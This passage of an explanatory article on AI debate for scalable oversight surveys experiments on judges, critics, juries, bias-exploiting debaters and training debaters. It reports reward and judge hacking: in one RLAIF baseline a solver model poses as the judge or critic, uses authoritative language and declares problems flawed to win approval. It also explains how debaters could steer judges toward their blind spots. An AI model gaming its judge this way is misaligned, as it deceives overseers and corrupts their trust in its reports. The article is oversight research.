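Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. The facts were probably in most of these models' training data, so a debate gave them little new information and could only reinforce or undermine what they had already learned. Gemma, the smallest of the six, answered almost three quarters of the questions correctly on its own but did no better than chance after a debate between two experts.

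To get AI judges that were wrong as often as people, Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold a true or a false general belief about the technology. The biggest difference between people and Claude Sonnet 4 was that debate had moved people with a false belief towards the truth, while it moved Claude slightly towards whatever it was told to believe. Claude's accuracy went from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one, although neither shift is significant. A consultant, who argues for only one side, moved Claude away from its assigned belief, from 92% to 75% correct with a true belief and from 11% to 21% with a false one. A judge tends to follow the argument when it hears only one side, but a debate always gives it an argument for what it already thinks.

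Other models reacted differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure, for example, rose from 3.5% to 20.2% when it was assigned a false belief. The instructions may have caused some of these differences, because they told the judge both to answer from an assigned perspective and to abandon it for good reasons. A model that has learned the facts about fusion and is told to deny them also differs from a person who has never thought much about the subject.

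An earlier study of prior beliefs, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, subjects on which people are likely to have firmer views. According to Carro and colleagues, debate beat consultancy there too, but it improved people's accuracy by less than it did with the unfamiliar technologies. People in the later study also started with lower accuracy, so the comparison doesn't prove that firm beliefs weaken the effect of debate.

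Rahman and colleagues' AI judges did best when the researchers gave them a human persona. In the later study, models with assigned beliefs ended up about as accurate as humans, and much less accurate than the same models without assigned beliefs. Both teams describe this as giving a model a belief, but the effect depends on how strongly the instruction overrides what the model knows.

Experiments with panels of AI judges that were assigned beliefs showed that agreement can mislead. When three copies of Claude had to reach a consensus after the debate, the panel's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven copies that could end in disagreement, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed five different models, minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time,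 and discussion raised the panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed judges also had different demographic personas, so the improvement may not come from the mix of models alone.

### A critic who is better than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests debate on harder tasks than judging factual statements. A proposer writes a program for a programming contest, or solves a visual puzzle by working out from examples how one grid of colours turns into another. A critic decides whether to agree with the answer, and both explain their reasoning. A weaker model, which can see the problem and the answer, then judges whether the answer is correct. The paper compares this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

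The researchers didn't score judges by plain accuracy. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, a judge who approves everything is 80% accurate and catches nothing. They computed an F1 score for each kind of answer instead. For wrong answers it is

2*c* / (2*c* + *m* + *f*),

where *c* is the number of wrong answers the judge caught, *m* the number it missed and *f* the number of correct answers it rejected. The score for correct answers works the same way, and the average of the two is called macro-F1. The judge who approves everything scores 0 on wrong answers and 0.89 on correct ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

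| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 |

The last two differences could be due to chance.

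Most of the judges' mistakes were false approvals. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 75 of the 120 puzzles and got 45 wrong. After hearing Pro defend its answers, Gemini 3 Flash approved 74 of the 75 correct ones but also 22 of the 45 wrong ones. With a critic, Flash approved all 75 correct answers and only 10 wrong ones. The quantity *a* − *b*, which determines how strongly approval rewards correctness, therefore rose from about 0.50 to 0.78.

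A critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the three pairings with large gains, the critic classified answers better than the judge did from the answer alone. In the other two, the critic and the judge were about equally good. This pattern comes from only five pairings, and the researchers present it as a hypothesis with some support.

A more familiar measure, whether the stronger model is better at checking answers than at producing them, did not predict the results. The stronger model was better at checking in every pairing, solving 60% to 74% of the problems and classifying 76% to 91% of the answers correctly. Approving every answer would have classified only 60% to 74% correctly, so the difference reflects real checking. This supports Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation, at least for programs and puzzles, but it held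 equally in the two pairings where debate had no effect. The results depended on whether the checker knew something the judge didn't.

The judge also has to use what it hears. In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, while the program under review rejected only sums below *n*. The judge then tried three nodes, where the sum is at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and saw that the program would wrongly accept a sum of 3. Without the critic, the judge had worked through the examples in the problem statement and approved the program.

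In a debate judged by gpt-oss-20B, the critic correctly said that a program failed when the input was 0, but misstated what the program would print. The judge replied that the program handled 0 as a special case. The program had no such case, which the judge could have seen by reading its three lines.

The researchers had another model, Claude Opus, review transcripts for signs that judges had done their own checking. In the three successful pairings, judges had done so in at least 91% of their correct verdicts after a full debate. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 82% with a consultant to 31% with a critic, perhaps because it left the checking to the critic. Nobody tested whether human reviewers would agree with these labels.

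Judges who heard a useful critic may have succeeded by copying its verdict. They scored within three points of the critic, and a judge who only copied would get the same score as the critic. The transcript reviews suggest that the judges did more than copy, but the critics in this study chose their own side and were not instructed to deceive. If a critic were as willing to attack sound answers as flawed ones, judges who checked its arguments would score differently from judges who copied its verdict.

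The rest of the debate added almost nothing. Judges who saw only the proposed answer and the critic's opening position did as well as those who saw a full debate, and the two versions led to the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases in the successful pairings. In the theorems, by contrast, each round narrows the dispute and the last one settles it. For approving or rejecting single answers, one independent critique worked as well as a debate and took less computation. Adding a second consultant did not significantly help one judge and made another worse.

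### Experts who may change their minds

Debaters have to defend their answer even when the other side has convinced them. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) dropped this rule in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Their two experts look for the crux, the premise or step that underlies their disagreement, and after each exchange either keep their answer or adopt the other's. Two statisticians arguing about the home-visit study might find that their disagreement depends on whether patients who quit belong in the analysis, and one of them might then concede. The process ends when the experts agree or after five turns, and a weak model gives the final verdict.

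The researchers collected 620 hard multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, averaged across three sets of questions and two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
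| Two separate opinions | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Cooperation | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| The better expert, without a judge | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

The judge's accuracy rose from 19.6% to 49.2% with debate, which is about what a judge who knows that one of two answers is right would get by guessing. On these questions, the experts' arguments narrowed the choice to two answers but gave the judge no usable help in choosing between them. The judge did better reading two separate opinions than watching the experts argue with each other.

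Cooperation did best on average, for a reason that has little to do with judging. Jiang and colleagues express the judge's accuracy approximately as

*P*(both experts end up right) + *P*(they still disagree) × *q*,

where *q* is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a disagreement. In a debate the experts always still disagree, so accuracy is just *q*, which falls towards one half as the judge gets weaker. When they cooperated, the experts agreed in all but 12 cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their joint answer 605 times out of 607. Its role was almost entirely to ratify what they had decided.

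This also explains why the weakest judges gained most from cooperation. With GPT-4o and Claude as experts, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with cooperation than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3 points worse. Stronger judges get more from a debate because their *q* is higher, while cooperation gives every judge roughly the same result. The comparison relies on one pair of experts because the judges paired with the other two models did not differ enough in ability.

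How well cooperation works therefore depends on whether experts concede for good reasons. The frequencies that Jiang and colleagues report imply that GPT-4o switched answers about 86% of the time when it was right and about 87% when it was wrong, so a concession was almost no evidence that its original answer was wrong. Kimi K2 gave up a right answer 27% of the time and a wrong one 48% of the time, and the pair that included it did much better. On the hardest questions, judges reached the right answer only about 38% of the time when GPT-4o and Claude worked together, compared with about 57% when judges read the two models' opinions separately.

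Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say that a dishonest model could defeat either protocol. A judge who accepts 605 of 607 joint answers would not notice the dishonesty. She might do better to ignore the discussion and follow the expert with the stronger record, a strategy that would have been right 64.6% of the time. This strategy relies on Goldman's evidence of past success, which can't distinguish between copies of one model.

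### Why the results disagree

The studies compare debate with different baselines. Kenton and colleagues compared it with the judge's own answers and found little gain when nothing was hidden from the judge. Carro and colleagues compared people's verdicts with their earlier guesses, which had been worse than chance. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which experts sincerely disagreed, so the wrong debater believed its own case and had plausible reasons for it. In Carro and colleagues' debates, one copy of Claude had to defend a false statement about facts it probably knew. It may be harder to argue well for a claim one knows to be false, which would make these debates easier to judge than a dispute between two sincere experts.

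The wording of the judge's instructions also affects the results. When Qwen3.5-35B was told to distrust the proposer and look for its own counterexamples, it scored 0.69 with a consultant and 0.83 with a debate. With simpler instructions, it scored 0.77 and 0.85. About half of debate's original advantage over consultancy therefore came from instructions that made the judge worse at consultancy. For gpt-oss-20B, the simpler instructions lowered every score, partly because it more often gave its verdict in an unreadable form.

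The answer key may also be wrong. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, debate appeared to mislead the judge, with a false approval rate of 90%, compared with 30% when the judge saw only the answer. The researchers traced this to errors in the tests. One task asked for a list of dates that included both the first and the last day. There are ten such dates from 1 to 10 January, but the test required nine. Both debaters counted ten and the judge agreed, so the test marked all of them wrong. An automated review found possible faults in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

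The best evidence that good rules can make up for a judge's ignorance comes from Carro and colleagues' human judges and from the three successful critics. The human judges knew little about the technologies and had no source text to consult, but still corrected far more mistakes than they introduced. When both models had a critic, Qwen3.5-35B scored as well as the much larger Qwen3.5-122B. But the critics helped by giving the judge a single objection it could check, so their success doesn't show that a long debate can help a judge resolve a dispute it otherwise couldn't.

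The sceptics can point to Jiang and colleagues' judges, who did about as well as chance on graduate-level questions they could rarely answer alone. Gemma's drop from 72.3% to 47.5% also fits their argument that a judge who can't assess an objection gains nothing by hearing it. But neither result shows that the judges failed because they lacked knowledge of the subject, since small models are worse at following arguments of every kind, as the weaker judge was in the debates about invented continents.

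The clearest test of whether the size of the gap between judge and experts decides how much debate helps is one in which only the judge changed. When researchers replaced Qwen3.5-35B with Qwen3.5-122B as the judge of the same programming debates, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. A judge close to the experts' level doesn't need much help. Kenton and colleagues found that debate could also fail when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, so it may work best when the gap is moderate. The results for human judges are hard to fit with this idea. On most measures, people were further from Claude Opus 4.5 than the AI judges were, yet they gained from debate when most of those judges did not. Either people bring something to a debate that benchmark scores don't capture, or they gained because they had more to learn from it.

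## Errors that judges make systematically

A long debate ends with the judge deciding whether one leaf claim is true, and the proofs about debate assume that she decides correctly. Real judges make mistakes, and the harm these cause depends on whether a debater can predict them.

Imagine that debates on some subject can end in any of 10,000 leaf claims, and that the judge always gets the same 100 of them wrong. If a debate ends at a random leaf, she misjudges it 1% of the time. But Alice can build a false argument from 20 leaf claims, where 19 are true and easy to judge and the only false one is among the 100. Alice then wins whichever leaf Bob disputes, because the judge correctly accepts the 19 true ones and wrongly accepts the false one.

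Alice doesn't need to know which leaves the judge gets wrong if she can keep trying. If she makes 69 false arguments, each with its false leaf in a different random place, there is a 50% chance that the judge will accept at least one. Bob can use the same errors against an honest opponent. A true argument with 20 random leaves has an 18% chance of containing at least one that the judge wrongly rejects, and this rises to 87% with 200 leaves.

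Random errors are easier to deal with than systematic ones because neither debater can steer the debate toward them. If three judges each make independent errors 1% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But if all three misjudge the same 100 leaves, the majority is still wrong on all 100.

Mistakes can collect in a judge's blind spots even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. If reviewers correct the errors they notice, the others remain. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that optimisation will concentrate AI research agents' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

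### Detective stories with a manipulated side

Professional judges also make predictable errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes experiments in which judges and jurors favoured evidence for what they already believed, gave too much weight to a starting figure and were influenced by how a problem was worded.

To test whether debaters could exploit such errors, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote 68 debates with language models about four detective stories. One side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each side made three speeches, and both used facts from the same story, which the human judges had not read. In 64 of the debates, one side used one of four techniques in its last two speeches:

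- anchoring, which organises the argument around the facts presented first
- fallacies, such as a false choice between two options
- jargon that sounds legal or technical but adds nothing
- extra length, including one more supporting reason

The other side's speeches stayed the same. The technique favoured the true accusation in half of these debates and the false one in the other half. Each of the 369 judges read one debate and earned a small bonus if they named the culprit.

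| Side using a technique | Judges | Share who chose the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

Liu and colleagues report an average shift of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side using a technique, which is half the difference between the last two rows. Estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own.

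However, judges chose the first speaker most often in the first row, where neither side used a technique, so there is no sign that the techniques helped the first speaker. That row has only 72 judges, so chance could explain its four-point difference from the second row, but not its 21-point difference from the third.

Liu and colleagues also filtered the debates. They showed each manipulated debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model switched its verdict to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points may therefore overstate the effect of a typical attempt at manipulation. But a debater trained to win would also keep whatever worked on its judge, so the filtering makes the experiment more like the situation that worries researchers.

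Judges correctly identified the culprit about 52% of the time. They were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, which Liu and colleagues treat as an effect of speaking order. But the accuser spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two, so the difference could also be because the latter two stories were harder.

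### Whether noticing the trick protects the judge

After giving their verdicts, judges said whether they had noticed biased arguing. About 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate said yes, but so did 49% of those who had read an unmanipulated one. The 88 judges who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the technique may not explain this difference, because the question came after the verdict, and someone who has just rejected an argument may be more willing to call it biased.

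Liu and colleagues also sorted judges by the reasons they gave. Among judges who had read a manipulated debate, 2 of the 8 who based their verdict on an inconsistency chose the manipulated side, compared with 119 of the 188 (63%) who gave other reasons. This fits the hope that judging form protects people from rhetoric, but eight people are too few to show much. A 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 8 runs from about 3% to 65%, which includes the 63% rate among the other judges.

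All eight judges who cited an inconsistency were judging the same story, the one that people found easiest, and all eight named the culprit. Whether they had "followed" the technique therefore depended only on which side had used it. It supported the true accusation in the versions two of them read and the false one in the versions the other six read. These judges may have resisted manipulation because the story contained a contradiction they could find.

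Physical evidence also helped in one story, about a stolen necklace. A guest's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet, while the other suspect, a colonel, wore a suit with large pockets. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 29 times out of 34, compared with 4 out of 16 for the rest. But across all the stories, judges who cited physical evidence still chose the manipulated side 69% of the time.

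The models in this study used techniques that the researchers chose, and did not adapt them to individual judges. AI systems may be able to persuade people much more effectively than these models did. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

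Both sides in a debate have this skill, so it matters whether persuasion helps a liar more than an honest opponent. In Khan and colleagues' study, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but the judges could read verified quotations, which limited what a liar could say. Success at raising donations doesn't show which side would gain when the judge can't check the claims.

### Judges who expect the AI to be right

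A judge can also make systematic errors before anyone argues with her, because she expects a capable system to be right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people knew that a language model was usually, but not always, correct.

In one study, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions after chatting with a model. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, and those who first read arguments it had written for both answers were right 73%. The arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

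The second experiment gave people far more time. Recchia and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants did the following:

1. They gave a probability for each of the two answers.
2. They read GPT-4's answer, which was right for 36 of the 48 questions. Half of the participants also got a list of points to research, written by the same model.
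3. They revised their probabilities.
4. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave their final probabilities.

Participants with the research list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. The difference was not significant, and always accepting GPT-4's answer would have scored 75%. Subject experts reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

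Participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One participant who researched a medical condition concluded that the AI must be correct because no source specifically disputed its answer.

Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a reviewer is 75% sure of an answer, and her research would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time and never cast doubt on a right one. If she finds no problem, she should become about 81% sure. But for the 30% of wrong answers where she finds a problem, her confidence should fall to zero, so her average confidence in wrong answers should drop from 75% to about 57%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead. Their research still helped somewhat, because their confidence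 rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reexamined the first trial of sandwiching, in which people chatting with a model had done better than either people or the model alone. Participants who answered exam questions correctly had taken an average of 4.5 conversational turns, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. The researchers suggest that people may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy could raise a team's score without anyone catching a mistake by the model, and it helps less as models come to know everything their users know. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so these data don't show how people reached their answers.

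Neither experiment tested a full debate, and Recchia and colleagues say their results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. But they recommend that other experiments let judges see the system's usual answer first. The hospital manager reads the system's report before she hears any objection to it, so she may already trust the conclusion when the debate begins.

### Replacing the judge with a jury

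One possible remedy is to replace the single judge with a diverse jury. Liu and colleagues cite *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) among work on the benefits and vulnerabilities of juries. The basic argument for juries is the Condorcet jury theorem, under which a large enough majority is very likely to be right. According to *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026), the theorem assumes that voters choose independently between two options and are each more likely to be right than wrong.

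Diversity matters because people with different training may have different blind spots. In the earlier example, suppose that three judges each misjudge 100 of the 10,000 leaves, and that their errors are independent. On average, only about three leaves will be misjudged by at least two of them. Alice then has about three places to hide a false claim instead of 100, but she can still win every time if she can find one. Choosing the judges from a large pool after the debaters have finished their arguments would make finding one harder, because she wouldn't know whose blind spots to aim for.

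A jury is wrong more often than a single judge when most people are prone to the same error, because voting amplifies whichever way people already lean. If a misleading argument persuades 60% of people, the majority of an eleven-person jury will be wrong about 75% of the time. Giving more weight to confident jurors would not necessarily help. In the detective debates, judges who chose one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time.

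Choosing a group of judges may also involve a trade-off between diversity and skill. *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge, 2025) describes a well-known theorem that the more diverse of two similarly sized groups generally does better than the more competent one, but notes that critics have questioned the theorem's mathematical rigour. In judging the readmissions study, a manager, a nurse and a statistician would probably notice more kinds of error than three managers. But if only the statistician can recognise the missing patients as a flaw, the other two may outvote her.

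For AI juries, researchers can measure how much the jurors' errors overlap. Let ε be each juror's error rate, *K* the number of jurors and ρ the average correlation between two jurors' errors. *SLMJury* (2026) gives the variance of the jury's error as

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*.

*K* jurors reduce the variance by as much as *K* / [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] independent jurors would. The variance is therefore inversely proportional to the number of jurors when ρ is 0, and adding jurors makes no difference when ρ is 1.

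The correlations can be very high. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found values of 0.944 to 0.972 on a benchmark for AI judges when juries used only Qwen3 models. By the formula above, nine such jurors are worth about 1.05 independent ones. Juries of MiniMax models had correlations of 0.664 to 0.706, so nine of those jurors are worth about 1.4 independent ones.

The same study found that juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), juries that used the median of their members' scores were not clearly better than their best member on any of seven sets of material. These studies had models grade answers rather than judge debates,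 but they show that different models can make the same mistakes.

Evidence can overlap in the same way as votes. If two studies support a claim but both use the same faulty hospital records, the second adds little to the first. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate may fail because it has no good way to combine evidence whose errors are related.

### Letting one debater overrule the judge

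Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, suggests changing the rules so that they tolerate a limited number of errors in unknown places. He assumes that people are wrong about at most a share ε of questions, without anyone knowing which ones. Alice argues for a claim, Bob argues against it, and Bob gets an extra power:

1. Bob selects a set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the total.
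2. If the debate reaches a question in this set, Bob may replace the human judge's answer with any answer he likes.
3. The judge's own answers to all other questions stand.

With 10,000 possible questions and ε set at 1%, Bob can select 100. If Alice has hidden a falsehood among the 100 questions the judge gets wrong, Bob can select exactly those and supply the right answers.

Bob can also misuse this power. If a true claim depends on all of 20 leaves, he can defeat it by changing one answer to no. If Alice's claim needs only a majority of 3,000 leaves, and 2,000 support it, she still has a majority of 1,900 after he reverses 100. Irving concludes that when both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that stays sound after any ε share of the answers has changed. True claims therefore lose if their only arguments are fragile, as in the protocol of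 Li and colleagues.

In practice, Bob couldn't list his choices because there are too many possible questions. Irving would save a copy of Bob before the debate, which he calls Cliff, and ask Cliff whether to reject each question as it comes up. Cliff starts from the same saved state every time, so he can't adjust his choices to suit Bob's earlier moves. The developer checks a sample of questions to make sure Cliff doesn't reject too many. However, Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving hasn't found a way around this. He is also unsure how much of the guarantee would hold if the debaters had limited computing power.

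The 1% limit on errors has to be measured over some set of questions. People might make few mistakes on the questions they normally meet but nearly always be wrong about the strange ones that trained debaters steer them towards. The developer could instead count errors among the questions that debates end in, which are easy to collect, but it is much harder to believe that people are right about 99% of those.

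In a comment, Wei Dai raised another problem with counting over a very broad collection, using questions about whether computer programs will stop. The same problem could arise in the hospital if only 60 of the 10,000 questions are relevant to the readmissions study. Bob can then select all 60, and Alice can't use any of the judge's answers to support her case.

Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when no answer key exists. Irving suggested two approaches. On some questions, the developer can compare the judge's answer with a more accurate one from a larger team with more expertise and time. Where no such comparison is possible, the developer could raise ε until the protocol starts to prevent useful work and then lower it slightly. Irving admits that the second approach "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by what still allows useful work rather than by what is safe.

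A single error rate may also be too simple. Another commenter pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or under someone's influence. *Can we trust the judge* proposes describing judges with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell true claims from false ones from a readiness to say yes. A judge who accepts 80% of true claims and 80% of false ones cannot tell them apart. A judge who accepts 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones can, despite being reluctant to say yes. The proposal also includes training debaters with a model of human biases, so that one can look for flaws in the other's argument that a person would miss.

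For questions where human judgement can't be trusted, Irving more modestly aims to find protocols that report uncertainty when a debate leads too far from the questions people usually answer well. He compares this with physics before relativity. Newton's laws fail at very high speeds, but physicists could know at which speeds they had tested the laws without knowing what would replace them. A debater could similarly show that a question lies outside the range where people's judgement has proved reliable, and the protocol would then give no verdict. The overseer would lose some answers that the AI systems know. Dai doubts that people can identify this range in philosophy, where they often accept wrong ideas and hold on to them.

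### Rules of evidence

Some errors are familiar enough that a developer can write rules against them. Courts have such rules to protect juries. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude even relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury or causing unfair prejudice substantially outweighs the evidence's value. Other rules limit the use of statements made outside court, and the use of a person's character as evidence of how they acted on a particular occasion.

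A debate could have similar rules. The developer could train debaters to avoid certain kinds of argument, or have a mediator remove them before the judge reads the transcript. A character limit prevents excess length without requiring any knowledge of the subject. The mediator could also require plain definitions for technical terms and show the judge both opening statements together, in random order.

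Fallacies are harder to exclude. Claiming that a drop in readmissions has only two possible explanations is a fallacy only if there is a third, and a mediator may need to know about hospitals to see it. In the dispute about the electricity box, a mediator could rule that the inventor's comparison was misleading only if they knew that the sun will eventually burn out. If the mediator is an AI model, debaters may learn to exploit its errors as well.

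Exclusion can also remove useful evidence. A ban on character evidence would stop a debater from mentioning that the same AI system had invented data in an earlier report. The manager can't follow the regression, so the system's record is one of the few things she can assess. The ban would do less harm if both debaters were copies of that system, since its record would count equally against both.

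Developers can test such rules more easily than courts can. A court rarely finds out for certain whether its verdict was right, and it can't repeat a trial with and without a piece of evidence. A developer can run the same debates with and without a rule, on questions with known answers, and see whether the rule prevents more wrong verdicts than it causes.

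## What happens when systems are trained to convince the judge

Most of the judges described so far heard arguments from people or models that had never been rewarded for winning that judge's approval. A rule that prevents wrong verdicts in such a test can stop working once a developer trains debaters under it. Training rewards whatever the judge approves, so debaters can learn arguments that cause mistakes the judge rarely makes on ordinary answers.

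Suppose a system can't solve a certain kind of problem, so all its answers are wrong, and the judge normally approves 10% of them. One answer in a hundred also claims that a second reviewer has confirmed the result, and the judge always approves those. Before training, this weakness raises the overall approval rate only from 10% to 10.9%. Suppose also that each round of training makes every kind of answer more common in proportion to how often the judge approves it. About 9% of the answers include the claim after one round, 50% after two and 91% after three. By then the judge approves 92% of the wrong answers, although the judge hasn't changed. This is judge hacking, which means winning approval by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right.

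### Earlier attempts

ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* reports serious problems in the code for Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, which had seemed a clear case of RLHF raising approval but not correctness. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model, which stood in for a human judge during training, was never given the story. The system therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing. When the reviewers gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and made a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared.

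Wen and colleagues told the reviewers that limited information was part of the design. The reviewers repeated only one of the three set-ups, without human evaluators. The hacking also disappeared when they used the newer model but still left the text out, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. The reviewers still think optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

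Researchers had also begun to train debaters. Anthropic (2023) described a plan to have a model debate itself before a judge trained on questions with known answers. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on the QuALITY stories, which they hid from the judge. They used a form of direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Michael said in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that debate was the only protocol they tested that showed a significant trend in this direction.

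The researchers assigned the sides in these debates, so a debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Such experiments can show whether training debaters helps the judge, but not whether it teaches them to give better answers of their own.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

A Google DeepMind team tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model rates the outputs instead of a person. The tasks were hard competition mathematics problems. The team had the right answers but used them only to measure the results, except in one comparison run. Debate training worked as follows:

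1. Alice, the solver, writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob, the critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. If six votes approve her answer, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.

Alice and Bob were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different instructions, and training updated its weights in both roles. Each could reason privately before writing. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. It could solve about 67% of the held-out test problems. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

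In the baseline, the judge read Alice's solution without a critique. In the comparison run, an answer checker replaced the judge, which showed roughly how well training could go with accurate rewards.

After training, the developer keeps only Alice's first answer. The team's blog post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts. Bob may lie, as long as the pressure improves Alice's answers. Irving and colleagues had hoped both debaters would learn to be honest.

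### How a correlation reveals judge hacking

Alice's reward can rise because she solves more problems or because she fools the judge more often. To tell these apart, the team compared the verdicts with the true answers using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let *TP* be the number of correct answers the judge approves and *FN* the number it rejects. Let *FP* be the number of wrong answers it approves and *TN* the number it rejects. Then

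MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)].

The MCC is 1 if every verdict is right, −1 if every verdict is wrong, and 0 if the judge approves correct and wrong answers at the same rate (*a* = *b* in the hospital manager's approval rate).

Suppose Alice solves 70 of 100 problems both early and late in training:

| | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Overall approval | MCC |
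|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 69% | 0.69 |
| Late | 69 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 93% | 0.33 |

Her reward has gone up by 24 points, but her mathematics has not improved. The judge is still right 75% of the time, though it would be right 70% of the time if it approved everything. The fall in the MCC shows how much weaker the correlation between its approval and the correctness of an answer has become.

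In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while the MCC fell, and her accuracy peaked and then declined. She began to insert passages in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. By 30% of the way through training, she did this about 90% of the time. She also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

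Hacking began sooner when the team trained on only a fifth of the problems. Skill at persuading the judge also transferred to new problems more easily than skill at solving them. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

### What debate changed

With Bob in the game, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Her late solutions still took shortcuts but no longer showed the same hacking behaviours. The best accuracy on held-out problems was also somewhat higher:

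| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reading the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer checker | 77.3% |

The answer checker's advantage over the baseline is the most that a better judging process could be expected to recover. Using the unrounded figures, debate recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

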